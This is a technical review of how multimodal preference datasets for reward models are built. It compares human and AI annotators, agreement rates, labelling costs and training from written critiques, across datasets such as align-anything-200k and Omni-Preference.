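A fixed list with separate scores, like Ji and colleagues' scheme, lets a developer compare thousands of pairs on the same terms and notice if a model is improving on one criterion while getting worse on another. But it misses any fault its designers didn't anticipate. Free-form criteria can cover such faults, but someone has to write them, and results under different criteria are hard to combine. A single rubric is the simplest to apply and works across understanding tasks, but it leaves out most of what distinguishes a good video from a good paragraph.

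The existing experiments don't show which scheme produces the best reward model. Jin and colleagues compared training with and without free-form criteria, and Kong and colleagues compared a rubric against no explanation. A full comparison would require labelling the same pairs under all three schemes, training a reward model on each set of labels, and testing every model on both overall preferences and single criteria.

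For a developer who has mostly text pairs, the results from Jin and colleagues support adding written criteria to them, including criteria that reverse the original label. This trains the reward model to apply a stated standard, a skill it can also use on answers about images or sound. For generated images, video and audio, separate scores are safer than a single total, because the experiment by Xu and colleagues shows that the total can rise even as outputs follow the prompt less closely.

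A developer can also combine separate scores with new weights when the product changes from knot lessons to advertisements, but can't recover those scores from an overall label. Separate scores do require more work from annotators. Under Ji and colleagues' scheme, annotators give 14 scores, with reasons, for one pair of videos, while an overall label requires a single choice.

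## How multimodal preference pairs are collected

Most projects can't pay people to give fourteen scores, with reasons, for every pair of videos, so dataset builders divide the work between people and AI models in different ways. The division matters to anyone who trains on the labels, because they may reflect people's preferences, GPT-4o's ratings or a mixture of the two.

### From prompt to label in align-anything-200k

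Ji and colleagues took their prompts, pictures, videos and recordings from 24 datasets. The videos include driving footage from BDD100K and first-person footage from Ego4D. AI models rewrote the prompts to suit each modality. For example, they might have changed "a video of a bowline" to a request for hands that tie the knot slowly and then pull it tight, which gives annotators movement to judge. The rewritten prompts test a generator harder, but they probably differ from what users type.

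Twenty-seven models then answered the prompts. Eight wrote the text answers, four answered questions about images, two about video and two about audio. Four generated images, four generated video and three generated audio.

After scoring an answer on each criterion, the annotator decides what the critique should cover, describes the answer's strengths and faults, suggests improvements, and combines these into one piece of feedback. For a flawed video about tying a knot, the feedback might read: "The hands never pass the end behind the standing part. Show that step before tightening the knot."

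GPT-4o helped human annotators with text and images, and Gemini 1.5 Pro helped them with video and audio. Ji and colleagues call the result a human preference dataset, but Jin and colleagues list its annotation as "GPT+Human", which is more accurate. A reward model trained on this dataset learns partly from the preferences of two AI models.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which helped label the pairs, also wrote some of the answers. Answers to video and audio questions came from Gemini 1.5 Pro and one Qwen model per task, so if a pair had one answer from each, Gemini would help judge its own answer against Qwen's. GPT-4o was in the same position with image questions. If either model favors its own style, the labels will be biased toward that style. Ji and colleagues compared AI labels with those of ten people on 100 pairs from each task. They found that AI models could partly replace people,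 but that AI and human labels agreed less when images, video or sound were involved.

The 45 human annotators were experienced but, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge, not diverse. This limitation affects judgments of aesthetics more than correctness. A small group of similar people can reliably tell whether a knot holds, but their taste in music or lighting may not match that of users elsewhere.

The team wanted help because the dataset was so large. If each of the 200,000 examples took one person five minutes, 45 people would each need about 370 hours, or more than nine full working weeks.

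### Four other ways to build a dataset

Other teams have made different trade-offs. Jin and colleagues labelled a small benchmark, Omni-RewardBench, themselves. For *INTERMT* (2025), Chen, Hong and colleagues had people judge multi-turn conversations instead of single answers. For VAPref-10K (August 2026), Huang and colleagues had people compare videos, including their sound. Kong and colleagues used only AI annotators to label Omni-Preference (February 2026).

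| Dataset | Size | Annotators | Unit of judgement | Quality control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| align-anything-200k | 200,000 examples in eight tasks | 45 people, with GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro | Each criterion, then the pair overall | Reasons for every score; comparison of AI and human labels on 100 pairs per task |
| Omni-RewardBench | 3,725 comparisons in nine tasks | Three doctoral students, all authors | Two answers under one written criterion | Three independent labels; 38% of samples discarded |
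| InterMT | 32,459 annotations; 52,600 conversations | An outsourced team | Each turn, then the whole conversation | Experts and authors recheck 5–10% |
| VAPref-10K | 10,300 comparisons | People | Two complete clips with sound, plus the reasons for the choice | AI-written explanations must match the human label and reasons |
| Omni-Preference | 41,000 pairs | GPT-4o-mini and Doubao-1.5-Pro | Two text answers about an image, video or recording | Both AI annotators must agree; people check 300 pairs |

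### Authors as annotators

Three students wrote the criteria for Omni-RewardBench and labelled the samples. They discarded 23% of the samples for poor criteria and 15% for disagreement, leaving 3,725 comparisons, which implies a starting set of about 6,000. If all three students labelled every sample that passed the check on criteria, they gave nearly 14,000 labels, or 3.7 for each published comparison, and this much work tends to keep careful benchmarks small.

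Authors understand the purpose of a criterion better than contractors who have only a set of guidelines, but they also know what they hope the benchmark will show. Jin and colleagues argue that explicit criteria limit the effect of the annotators' backgrounds. This is plausible for the labels, since most people would agree on whether a glass of beer is easy to recognize. It is less convincing for the choice of criteria, because three computer scientists decided which qualities were worth comparing. Dropping the samples on which they disagreed made the labels more consistent, but it also removed questions on which reasonable people differ.

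### Judging whole conversations

A user who asks for a picture of a vase may see the result and then want the vase moved or restyled. Chen and colleagues built InterMT to record such preferences, which appear only after the first answer.

They started with 100,000 examples of images with text, of which 72% came from public datasets, 23% from the web and 5% from their own writing. Filtering and rewriting reduced these to 15,604 opening questions. AI models then played both the user and the assistant:

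1. One or more models propose ten follow-up questions, and the system keeps one to three of them.
2. The system samples more than ten answers to each question it kept, with several possible images for each, and usually keeps two to four.
3. GPT-4o checks where an answer needs an image and whether to generate it, edit an existing one or search the web for one.
4. The process repeats for the next turn, so the conversation branches like a tree.

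With two questions and three answers at every turn, a five-turn tree contains 7,776 possible conversations. Chen and colleagues pruned it heavily, producing at least eight conversations for each opening question, or about 125,000 in all. They kept 52,600, with an average of 5.33 images each.

The annotators rated single turns on four criteria and whole conversations on five. The ratings at the two levels can differ because a conversation made up of good answers can still drift from what the user wanted or omit a crucial step. Chen and colleagues found turn-level labels more effective for training a judge than conversation-level labels, which often missed finer preferences.

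InterMT covers multi-turn conversations, which the other four datasets lack, but the conversations that people judged were generated by models. A real user might have given up after the second bad picture or asked for something the models didn't think to include. The dataset also has no audio or video.

### Judging picture and sound together

To make their prompts, Huang and colleagues cut 10,173 clips from YouTube, the Chinese site Bilibili, films and television series into segments of 5 to 10 seconds. One AI model described each segment, and another turned the description into a prompt by removing the timestamps. About 9,000 prompts remained after filtering.

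This method produces prompts in which sights and sounds belong together, such as a conversation in a noisy café. But the prompts are far more detailed than most user requests. One describes two schoolgirls in a tea room in enough detail to include the cherry at the bottom of each glass.

The annotators watched two clips made from the same prompt, chose one and marked which of five qualities justified the choice: match with the prompt, consistency of picture and sound, audio quality, video quality, and completeness. Huang and colleagues avoided numerical scores because one annotator's 6 may be another's 8, while both can say which clip they prefer.

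The marked reasons give more information than a label alone but less than a full set of scores. Suppose an annotator prefers the flickering bowline video because it shows every step, and marks "match with the prompt". The record omits the annotator's view that the other clip looked better, which the aesthetics scores in Ji and colleagues' scheme would show.

Huang and colleagues also controlled how difficult the pairs were. Each of the 9,146 training pairs in VAPref-10K contains two clips from the same generator that differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting noise. Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled a separate set of 4,390 easy pairs, in which one generator was usually much better than the other.

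### Labelling without people

The written answers in Omni-Preference are easy to produce. Kong and colleagues gave each question about an image, video or recording to a stronger and a weaker model. GPT-4o-mini and ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro then each scored and compared the two answers using the five-criterion rubric.

The system discarded a pair if the two AI annotators chose different answers or if either called a tie. Otherwise, it averaged their scores and kept or combined their explanations. It also removed pairs with near-identical answers, verdicts that contradicted the scores, or two poor answers.

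The process reduces each video to 32 frames. In a two-minute video, these frames are almost four seconds apart, so neither the answers nor the labels can reliably reflect brief events. The process also cuts answers off at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so models can learn little from the dataset about long explanations.

### Why multimodal pairs take more time

An annotator can skim two paragraphs or look at two pictures side by side, but has to play two recordings one after the other. The annotator may also have to replay a clip to judge a fault that lasts half a second.

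In Omni-RewardBench's video-understanding task, the videos last 207 seconds on average, while the two answers about each video total roughly 200 words, which most people can read in under a minute. Annotators therefore spend most of their time watching the video, even though they are comparing texts. The task's 443 comparisons probably come from about 170 pairs of answers, since each pair has an average of 2.6 criteria. If each of the three students watched the video once for every pair, playback alone took about 29 hours in total.

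Playing both clips once in all 9,146 VAPref-10K training pairs would take 25 to 51 hours, assuming the generated clips are as long as the footage behind their prompts. Annotators would need at least this long, since the estimate excludes time for replaying clips, choosing between them and giving reasons.

Kong and colleagues timed their trained judge on a single RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. It took 3.6 seconds to judge a pair of answers about an image, 4.0 seconds for video and 3.7 seconds for audio with video. At four seconds each, 41,000 pairs would take about 46 hours. LLaVA-Critic, which writes shorter judgements, took 1.5 seconds per image pair.

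The judge is almost as fast with video as with images, partly because it skips most of the video. In Kong and colleagues' evaluations, it received 20 frames per video, or about one every ten seconds for a 207-second video. An annotator who saw only those frames would also be quick, but would miss a finger that vanishes between them.

### Why the answers cost more to generate

Text answers take so little compute that a builder can generate many and keep the most useful pairs. Doing the same with other media takes much more. Chameleon-7B, the model behind the mixed answers in align-anything-200k, represents one 512 by 512 pixel image as 1,024 tokens. Written answers to text prompts in Omni-RewardBench average 222 tokens, so one such image takes as many tokens as four or five written answers. Video needs much more compute than images. When Huang and colleagues later trained LTX-2, a generator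 with 19 billion parameters, each clip had 121 frames, and the model refined the whole clip in 20 steps.

Generating extra candidates to select from multiplies the expense. In InterMT, most of the sampled answers never reached an annotator. Jin and colleagues avoided much of this cost by reusing images and videos that earlier projects had generated, but a benchmark built this way includes the mistakes of older generators. Their image comparisons include outputs from DALL-E mini and the first version of Stable Diffusion, whose faults are much cruder than those of recent models.

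### Few sources for audio

The images in Omni-RewardBench come from 27 generators, the videos from eight, and the generated sounds from only one. The audio in align-anything-200k comes from AudioLDM 2, Tango 2 and Stable Audio Open.

A preference label can record only a difference between two answers. If every available generator adds a faint metallic ring to voices, both clips in every pair will have it, and no label will penalize it. A reward model trained on these pairs would give high scores to ringing voices. Adding clips from another generator or pairing real recordings with generated ones could solve this problem, but adding annotators can't.

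### Pairs that differ in many ways

The builder of a text dataset can test whether people care about a missing step by deleting one sentence from a set of instructions and keeping the rest the same. This is difficult with generated video, because a new prompt or random seed may change the hands, the lighting, the color of objects and the speed of movement as well as the step.

Separate scores, stated criteria and recorded reasons can help to identify which change mattered, but annotators may be unable to judge the qualities separately. In InterMT, ratings of how well an image matches its text correlate with ratings of how good the image looks, at up to 0.81. Chen and colleagues suggest that annotators need to perceive an image clearly before they can judge how it fits the text. A halo effect, in which an attractive image gets higher ratings for everything, is another possible explanation.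 If so, some of the ratings for text match partly reflect appearance, and a reward model trained on them will favor attractive images over those that match the text better.

### What contrasting strong and weak models teaches

The easiest way to label a pair is to assume that the stronger model wrote the better answer. Omni-Preference shows how often this assumption fails. Kong and colleagues used model strength only to create pairs, and recorded how often each AI annotator preferred the weaker model's answer.

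| Questions about | Stronger model | Weaker model | Weaker preferred by GPT-4o-mini (%) | Weaker preferred by Doubao (%) | Pairs discarded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.6 | 2.1 | 10.1 |
| Images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 14.0 | 16.9 | 16.6 |
| Video | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 11.3 | 16.8 | 19.4 |
| Audio | R1-AQA-7B | Qwen2-Audio-7B | 18.1 | 20.2 | 21.1 |
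| Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Qwen2-Audio-7B | 28.8 | 25.1 | 26.6 |
| Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 31.9 | 28.4 | 28.7 |

For the last pair of audio models, labels based on strength alone would contradict the AI annotators in almost a third of cases.

The first row has the fewest reversals, but it may be the least useful for training. Excluding ties, GPT-4o-mini preferred the stronger model's answer in 93% of these pairs and Doubao in 98%. A reward model could predict nearly every label by learning to recognize how LLaVA-1.5 writes. This is another text-only shortcut. A reward model that has learned it will be little help in choosing between two answers from the same model, which best-of-n sampling requires and RLHF usually does too.

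The same danger exists in generated media. Huang and colleagues warn that a judge trained only on easy pairs may rely on superficial features of particular generators. In their hard pairs, both clips come from the same generator and share its typical look and sound, so these can't predict the label. However, such pairs cover only the faults of the chosen generators. To check for this, Huang and colleagues tested their judge on 500 pairs from five commercial generators that were not used in training. Its accuracy was 63.4%, slightly below the 66.0% it reached on close pairs from familiar generators.

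Kong and colleagues also have evidence that their judge learned more than the style of the stronger models. It improved on its starting model by an average of 12.0 points on test pairs that the AI annotators scored almost equally, compared with 6.6 points on pairs with a wide gap in scores. A judge that relied on crude differences between models should have improved mainly on the wide-gap pairs. But the starting model was weaker on the close pairs, which left more room for improvement there.

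A builder can reduce the risk by including pairs in which both responses come from the same model, and by making sure that each model wins some comparisons and loses others. The check with blank images would also reveal this shortcut, because a model's writing style is still recognizable without the real image.

### The case for AI annotators

AI annotators are fast and can write 14 scores and reasons for each of thousands of pairs without tiring. They also let a small team collect data for modalities that few people have labelled. Kong and colleagues produced 11,800 pairs about audio this way, more than many human-labelled audio datasets contain.

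The labels can be reasonably accurate. In the human review of 300 pairs from Omni-Preference, the majority choice matched the dataset's label for 83% of pairs. About half of the sampled pairs were close rather than clear, compared with only 28% of the full dataset, so the labels as a whole may be somewhat more accurate than this. In a pilot study by Huang and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human annotators on 80% of 200 easy pairs of videos with sound.

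Kong and colleagues also compared their data, Omni-Preference, with an equal number of examples from LLaVA-Critic's training set. On reasoning questions about images, the judge trained on Omni-Preference scored 60.5% after the first stage of training and 68.0% after the second, while the judge trained on LLaVA-Critic's data scored 58.3% and 58.8%. The two datasets used different reward rules in the second stage, so most of the final advantage may come from the rules. The experiment also did not include human labels for the same pairs.

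### The case against them

AI annotators do worst on the pairs whose labels would be most informative. On 200 pairs in which both clips came from the same generator, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the sample is small, the true figure could be between about 53% and 67%. Human annotators also disagree about close pairs, so no judge could reach 100%. Still, Huang and colleagues considered the AI labels too unreliable to use and had people label all 9,146 hard pairs.

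AI annotators also have difficulty with longer material. In InterMT, they agreed with people on about 60% of judgements of single turns and on a clearly smaller share of judgements of whole conversations. Chen and colleagues advise against replacing human annotators with AI until AI feedback has been shown to be reliable.

AI annotators also have trouble with sound. GPT-4o-mini picked the preferred answer in 73.1% of text comparisons from HH-RLHF, but in only 58.2% when Kong and colleagues turned the prompts into speech. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 72.9% to 60.1%. The text and speech tests may not have used identical pairs. GPT-4o-mini was one of the two annotators of Omni-Preference, so its audio labels deserve more suspicion than its image labels. Newer models may handle speech better.

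Requiring two AI annotators to agree on a label does not catch the mistakes they share. If two annotators disagreed on 20% of pairs and made their mistakes independently, each would be right about 89% of the time. They would rarely make the same mistake, so about 98% of the labels they agreed on would be correct. Kong and colleagues discarded 10% to 29% of pairs, for disagreement and other reasons, yet human reviewers matched only 83% of the remaining labels. Part of the gap arises because the reviewers could call two answers equal, which counted as a mismatch. The rest suggests that the two annotators, GPT-4o-mini and Doubao, often make the same mistakes.

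### Dividing the work

Huang and colleagues used both people and Gemini to create the training data for their judge, VA-Judger. People chose the better clip in each hard pair and marked the qualities that made it better. Gemini then wrote a detailed comparison with scores. The team kept a comparison only if it favored the same clip as the human annotator and gave that clip a higher score on every quality the annotator had marked. This left comparisons for 4,436 of the 9,146 pairs.

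People decide which response is better, and AI does the laborious work of writing the explanations. As a side effect, the surviving half leans toward pairs that Gemini could judge correctly. Huang and colleagues compensated in the last stage of training by using the human choices and reasons for almost all the hard pairs and no explanations from Gemini.

A developer with a smaller budget could have two AI annotators label every pair and pay people to label the pairs on which they disagree. Kong and colleagues discarded those pairs, which removes many of the close comparisons that a reward model most needs in its training data. If the AI annotators disagree on a fifth of the pairs, people should label that fifth and a random sample of the rest, because checking pairs on which the annotators agree is the only way to find the mistakes that both models make.

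## Annotator agreement and written feedback

Paying people to label the hardest pairs helps only if they can tell which answer is better. Agreement is a rough check of this, because two annotators who both recognize the better answer will choose the same one. Ji and colleagues used ten annotators to measure agreement on 100 pairs from each of their eight tasks, with and without language feedback (the written critiques in align-anything-200k). The table shows agreement in percent.

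| Task | Without language feedback | With language feedback | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2T | 73.2 | 74.1 | +0.9 |
| T2I | 63.2 | 69.2 | +6.0 |
| TI2TI | 62.7 | 68.3 | +5.6 |
| TI2T | 62.5 | 70.5 | +8.0 |
| TV2T | 62.1 | 67.2 | +5.1 |
| TA2T | 61.8 | 68.6 | +6.8 |
| T2V | 60.8 | 65.8 | +5.0 |
| T2A | 58.7 | 64.3 | +5.6 |

Without feedback, agreement between annotators on text was 23 points above the 50% expected from guessing, but on generated audio it was only 9 points above. Agreement was hardly better on understanding tasks than on generation tasks, even though the answers in understanding tasks are text. People seem to disagree about as much when checking a paragraph against a picture or a recording as when comparing two pictures. AI labels also differed more from human labels outside text-only tasks.

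Ji and colleagues don't fully define their agreement measure. It is probably the share of comparisons on which two annotators match. It is unlikely to be the share of annotators who side with the majority, because ten people choosing at random would average 62% on that measure, which is higher than the figure for generated audio. They also don't explain the published margins, which are wide for some tasks (7.7 points for mixed answers, compared with 2.1 for text). With 100 pairs per task, chance could explain the differences of a few points among the seven tasks other than text, but probably not the gap between those tasks and text.

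### Why agreement differs between datasets

Agreement on text isn't always this high. Broukhim and colleagues collected published agreement rates of 73% to 77% for text summaries, 63% for judgements of helpful and harmless text answers, and 60% for music. The rate for helpful and harmless answers, a standard kind of text preference data, is no higher than the rate for Ji and colleagues' image comparisons.

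Broukhim and colleagues also compared how consistent their readers and listeners were, using the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from the answers rather than the raters. For a single rater, it was 0.31 for listeners and 0.24 for readers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Listening in itself therefore doesn't make people less consistent. These listeners heard a synthetic voice read written answers, so they were mostly judging words. Low agreement on generated sounds probably has more to do with the qualities people have to judge, such as whether rain sounds like rain.

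Raters often disagree when judging voices. In *SpeechCritic* (2026), raters heard an English utterance and two versions of it in another language, and had to pick the better version. Based on the published counts of unanimous and split votes, two raters would have agreed on about 73% of the Japanese pairs and 65% of the Spanish ones. In *SpeechJudge* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 69 annotators compared 99,000 pairs of synthetic speech for naturalness. All the annotators of a pair agreed in only 51.5% of cases, though they could also call a tie. Agreement was lower for expressive speech, which included emotional, accented and whispered voices.

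Agreement also depends on how close the two answers are in quality. According to *Human Preference Score v2*, annotators agreed less about images from models of similar quality than about images from models far apart in quality. Ji and colleagues' text answers came from eight models, ranging from Alpaca-7B to the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, so many text pairs may have had an obvious winner. Their sounds came from three generators that may have been closer in quality. But closeness in quality can't fully explain low agreement, because annotators agreed on only 62.1% of the pairs of answers about video, which came from Gemini 1.5 Pro and the much smaller Qwen2-VL-7B.

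The number of options annotators have also affects agreement percentages. In *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), agreement among five annotators was 54.7% when they compared two generated videos and 77.3% when they marked single videos as pass or fail. The pass-or-fail labels were more consistent, but by less than these percentages suggest. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.35 for comparisons and 0.49 for single videos. Those values imply that guessing would give about 30% agreement on the comparisons, which is possible only if the annotators had more than two options.

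A similar correction lowers the apparent agreement on music. In *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (2025), three annotators reached a majority on 88% of comparisons for musicality and 76% for sound fidelity. Ties made up 19% and 25% of the votes, respectively. If a majority means two matching votes, random votes in those proportions would produce one on about 81% of musicality pairs and 79% of fidelity pairs, so the fidelity votes were no more consistent than chance.

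Several datasets report much higher agreement because they ask clearer questions or leave out difficult pairs. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.68 for pairs of images in which only one matches the prompt. *UVE* (2025) reports 0.80 for generated videos, but its annotators skipped every pair they weren't sure about. Jin and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha, which is a comparable scale, of 0.70 for comparisons under a written criterion, but they discarded samples on which annotators couldn't reach a consensus. On the same scale, assuming two equally common options, Ji and colleagues' results would be about 0.46 for text and 0.17 for generated audio.

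### How many annotators a reliable label takes

A simple model turns agreement into a cost. Suppose every pair has one correct label and each annotator finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so agreement is

a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p, and taking the solution in which annotators do better than chance, gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

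For text, a is 0.732 and p is about 0.84. For generated audio, a is 0.587 and p is about 0.71. The table shows the results of this formula for five of the tasks, along with how often a majority of three or five annotators would be right.

| Task | Agreement (%) | One annotator correct (%) | Majority of three correct (%) | Majority of five correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2T | 73.2 | 84 | 93 | 97 |
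| T2I | 63.2 | 76 | 85 | 90 |
| TI2T | 62.5 | 75 | 84 | 90 |
| T2V | 60.8 | 73 | 82 | 88 |
| T2A | 58.7 | 71 | 79 | 85 |

Five people labelling generated audio would be about as reliable as one person labelling text. For images, three would be enough.

Each audio judgement also takes longer. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, a trial took listeners 136 seconds on average and readers 79 seconds. At those speeds, labelling 10,000 text pairs once would take about 220 hours, and labelling 10,000 audio pairs five times would take about 1,890 hours. At the participants' rate of $12 an hour, the labels would cost roughly $2,600 for text and $22,700 for audio. These trials used spoken answers, and short sound effects would take less time.

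A developer using the labels for training may not need five votes on every pair. If the reward model has enough pairs to learn from, random errors shrink the differences between its scores without reversing the ranking. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting score difference between a clearly better answer and a clearly worse one is about 1.66 if 84% of labels are correct, and 0.89 if 71% are.

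In simple estimation problems, each noisy label's contribution is proportional to 2a − 1, which is 0.46 for text and 0.17 for generated audio. About 2.7 audio labels, each on a different pair, would then contribute as much as one text label. Collecting them costs less than collecting five votes on the same pair, as long as the extra clips don't cost too much to generate. This reasoning doesn't apply to test sets, where the label on each pair decides whether a judge gets credit for it.

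Under the model, an automatic judge that was always right would match a single audio annotator 71% of the time, while two annotators match each other only 58.7% of the time. Agreement between people is therefore not a ceiling for an automatic judge, although *GSRM* (2026), which describes a reward model for speech, treats the consistency of human raters as one.

### Where the calculation could go wrong

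The assumption that every pair is equally difficult is probably false. If instead some pairs are obvious to everyone and the rest are toss-ups, agreement of 58.7% would mean that 17.4% of audio pairs are obvious. A majority of five would then do no better than one annotator, because annotators have no shared preference on the toss-ups.

Real data lies between these extremes. Broukhim and colleagues sorted prompts by how differently AI models rated the two answers, then checked how often one human rating picked the same winner as the full panel of about nine people. The single rating matched the panel on 76% to 78% of prompts where the AI ratings were furthest apart, and on 49% to 52% where they were closest. Extra votes therefore help less on many close pairs than the table suggests.

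Annotators' errors may also be correlated. In the same study, people rated whichever answer came second about 2.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, whether they read or listened. If every annotator hears the clips in the same order, they will share this bias, and a majority vote won't remove it. Varying the order across annotators avoids this problem. Shared errors also raise agreement, so the formula would overestimate annotators' accuracy.

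For music, voices and pictures, the most doubtful assumption is that a correct label exists. Two people can disagree about a melody without either being wrong, and the majority label then records the more common taste. One person's standards can also change. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes an annotator who rated some of the same images again after six months. The two sets of ratings agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.54. They seemed to differ because the annotator had become more sensitive to errors in how the images represented people, rather than because the images were ambiguous, so treating the earlier ratings as noise would ignore what the annotator had learned.

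Pooling votes appears to help in practice. *DRAMA-Eval* (2026) compares an AI judge of generated conversations with people's choices on six qualities. The judge agreed with individual annotators 65% to 73% of the time and with the most common human label 66% to 82% of the time, and agreement was higher with the pooled label on every quality. Some of this improvement comes from excluding cases in which no label received two votes from the pooled comparison.

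### Getting more from each label

Dataset builders can also collect more votes on harder pairs. Broukhim and colleagues suggest rating the answers with an AI model first. A pair gets two human raters if the AI scores differ by more than 9 points for audio or 23 for text, and three otherwise. They estimate that this saves about a third of the annotation cost on the pairs that need only two. But by their own results, two or three raters are too few for good reliability. By the usual thresholds, a single rater gave poor reliability in both media, three or four gave moderate reliability, and good reliability took about nine. For images, Ma and colleagues collected scores from 9 to 19 experts per image and required agreement of 0.9.

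Asking annotators a different question may be cheaper than hiring more of them. Lian and colleagues had annotators mark each video as pass or fail for physical plausibility, deformed subjects and match with the prompt, then paired any passing video with any failing one, even from different prompts. A passing video of a knot could therefore be preferred to a failing video of a waterfall. Unlike ordinary preference pairs, these pairs also put scores from different prompts on a common scale.

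On videos from unfamiliar generators, the resulting reward model was 80.1% accurate on plausibility and deformity, compared with 71.6% for the best rival. On matching the prompt, it scored 60.3%, no better than the best rival's 60.5%. Pairs from different prompts would plausibly help less with prompt matching, since a flaw like a six-fingered hand can be judged without knowing the prompt.

Another approach avoids human labels. *IsoVRBench* (2026) describes pairs made by changing one property of a generated video, such as the order of events, and keeping the rest fixed. The change determines the label. A reward model trained on these pairs beat a counterpart trained on a larger human-labelled dataset by 3.8 points on VBench-2.0, and combining the two kinds of data brought further gains. The method covers only faults that dataset builders know how to introduce, and it can't show how people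 weigh a small flicker against a missing step.

### What a critique does to agreement

Language feedback raised agreement by 5 to 8 points on every task except text. If the simple model still held, one annotator's accuracy would rise from 71% to 77% for generated audio and from 75% to 82% for image questions. Audio would then need a majority vote of three annotators instead of five.

However, it isn't clear that the annotators became more accurate. Ji and colleagues don't explain whether each annotator wrote a critique before choosing or read someone else's. Writing a critique could help annotators notice faults they would otherwise miss, but reading the same critique could steer them all toward the same answer. For example, ten annotators who read that the echo in a choir recording is unnatural may mark the clip down even though the prompt asked for a cathedral.

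Agreement can be harder to interpret when annotators see written feedback before they judge. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), a study of voice assistants, people read an AI judge's written evidence and then marked replies as pass or fail on specific points. They agreed with the judge on 82.6% of the points but with one another on only 79.3%. The judge may have been as good as another annotator, as the paper concludes, but its evidence may also have influenced the annotators.

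Researchers could tell these explanations apart by using pairs with a known fault, like those in IsoVRBench. One group of annotators would write critiques, another would read them and a third would do neither. If feedback improves judgement, both agreement and the share of correct choices should rise, even when some of the critiques are misleading.

### Learning from language feedback

Ji and colleagues also use the critiques for training, in a method they call learning from language feedback. It draws on Constitutional AI, an earlier method in which a language model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. The steps are as follows:

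1. Developers train a copy of the original model on prompts, answers and the feedback that annotators gave. This copy, the feedback model, learns to write a critique and suggest improvements.
2. The original model answers a new prompt.
3. The feedback model criticizes that answer.
4. The original model answers again, with the suggested improvements added to the prompt.
5. The revised answer becomes the preferred one in a new preference pair, and the first answer becomes the rejected one.
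6. Developers train the original model on the new pairs, using DPO or a reward model and PPO.

The feedback model learns by next-word prediction, with the loss

loss = −log P(c | x, y)

where x is the prompt, y the answer and c the feedback.

Suppose a user sends a photo of a half-tied bowline and asks what to do next. The original model's answer is, "Tuck the end back through the loop." The feedback model's critique is that the end hasn't yet gone behind the standing part, and the revised answer adds that step. The two answers differ mainly in the fault the critique identified, whereas two answers from unrelated models might also differ in length, tone and detail.

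The critique is text even if the answer is a picture, so the same procedure can work for several modalities. Text-only data is still insufficient, because whoever writes the original feedback has to look at the picture or listen to the recording, and the feedback model needs it as input too.

Nobody checks that each revision is an improvement. To test the feedback model, Ji and colleagues had AI judges compare revised answers with the originals on new prompts. They also tried using the original model as its own critic, without training it on feedback. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the judges preferred the revised answer.

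| Task | Original model as critic | Trained feedback model |
|---|---|---|
| TI2T | 44.8 | 57.8 |
| TA2T | 47.5 | 64.5 |
| TV2T | 39.6 | 63.8 |
| T2I | 33.4 | 56.9 |
| TI2TI | 41.8 | 67.2 |

Models without feedback training usually produced revisions that were no better than the originals, especially for generated images. The human and AI critiques in the dataset therefore gave the models something they couldn't produce themselves.

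Even with the trained feedback model, revised answers did not win in 33% to 43% of comparisons. Some of these may have been ties, but the training method labels every revision as better. The synthetic pairs could therefore contain at least as many wrong labels as pairs labelled by one person. The judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, may also have overrated the revisions, because they had helped annotate the dataset and may favor revisions that follow advice like their own.

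### Gains and failures

Ji and colleagues compared ordinary preference pairs with an equal number of synthetic ones. The table shows benchmark scores, where "LF" means learning from language feedback. Higher scores are better, and the benchmarks use different scales.

| Task and benchmark | Model | Original | DPO | DPO with LF | PPO | PPO with LF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI2T, LLaVA-Bench | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 90.03 | 88.20 | 97.36 | 92.67 | 98.76 |
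| TI2T, LLaVA-Bench | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 90.46 | 98.36 | 100.33 | 95.63 | 100.59 |
| TI2T, MIA-Bench | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.15 | 64.30 | 65.32 | 70.94 | 72.59 |
| TI2T, MIA-Bench | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 70.34 | 70.72 | 75.43 | 76.57 | 80.26 |
| T2I, ImageReward | Chameleon-7B | −0.80 | −0.65 | −0.46 | −0.52 | −0.44 |
| T2I, HPS v2 | Chameleon-7B | 25.19 | 25.56 | 25.62 | 25.56 | 25.71 |
| TI2TI, InterleavedBench | Chameleon-7B | 1.63 | 1.65 | 1.70 | 1.35 | 1.78 |
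| TV2T, Video-ChatGPT | Qwen2-VL-7B | 3.01 | 3.03 | 3.29 | 3.02 | 3.05 |
| TA2T, AIR-Bench | Qwen2-Audio-7B | 6.61 | 6.64 | 6.71 | 6.49 | 6.63 |

Language feedback gave the better result in all 18 comparisons. This consistency is the best evidence for the method, although the comparisons overlap because several use the same model.

Training on ordinary preference pairs sometimes made models worse. DPO lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on LLaVA-Bench from 90.0 to 88.2, whereas DPO with language feedback raised it to 97.4. PPO made Chameleon worse at mixed answers and Qwen2-Audio worse at audio questions, but PPO with language feedback improved both. The LLaVA-Bench result deserves some caution because the test has only 90 questions about 30 images. On MIA-Bench, which has 400 image and instruction pairs, ordinary DPO raised the same model's score by about three points.

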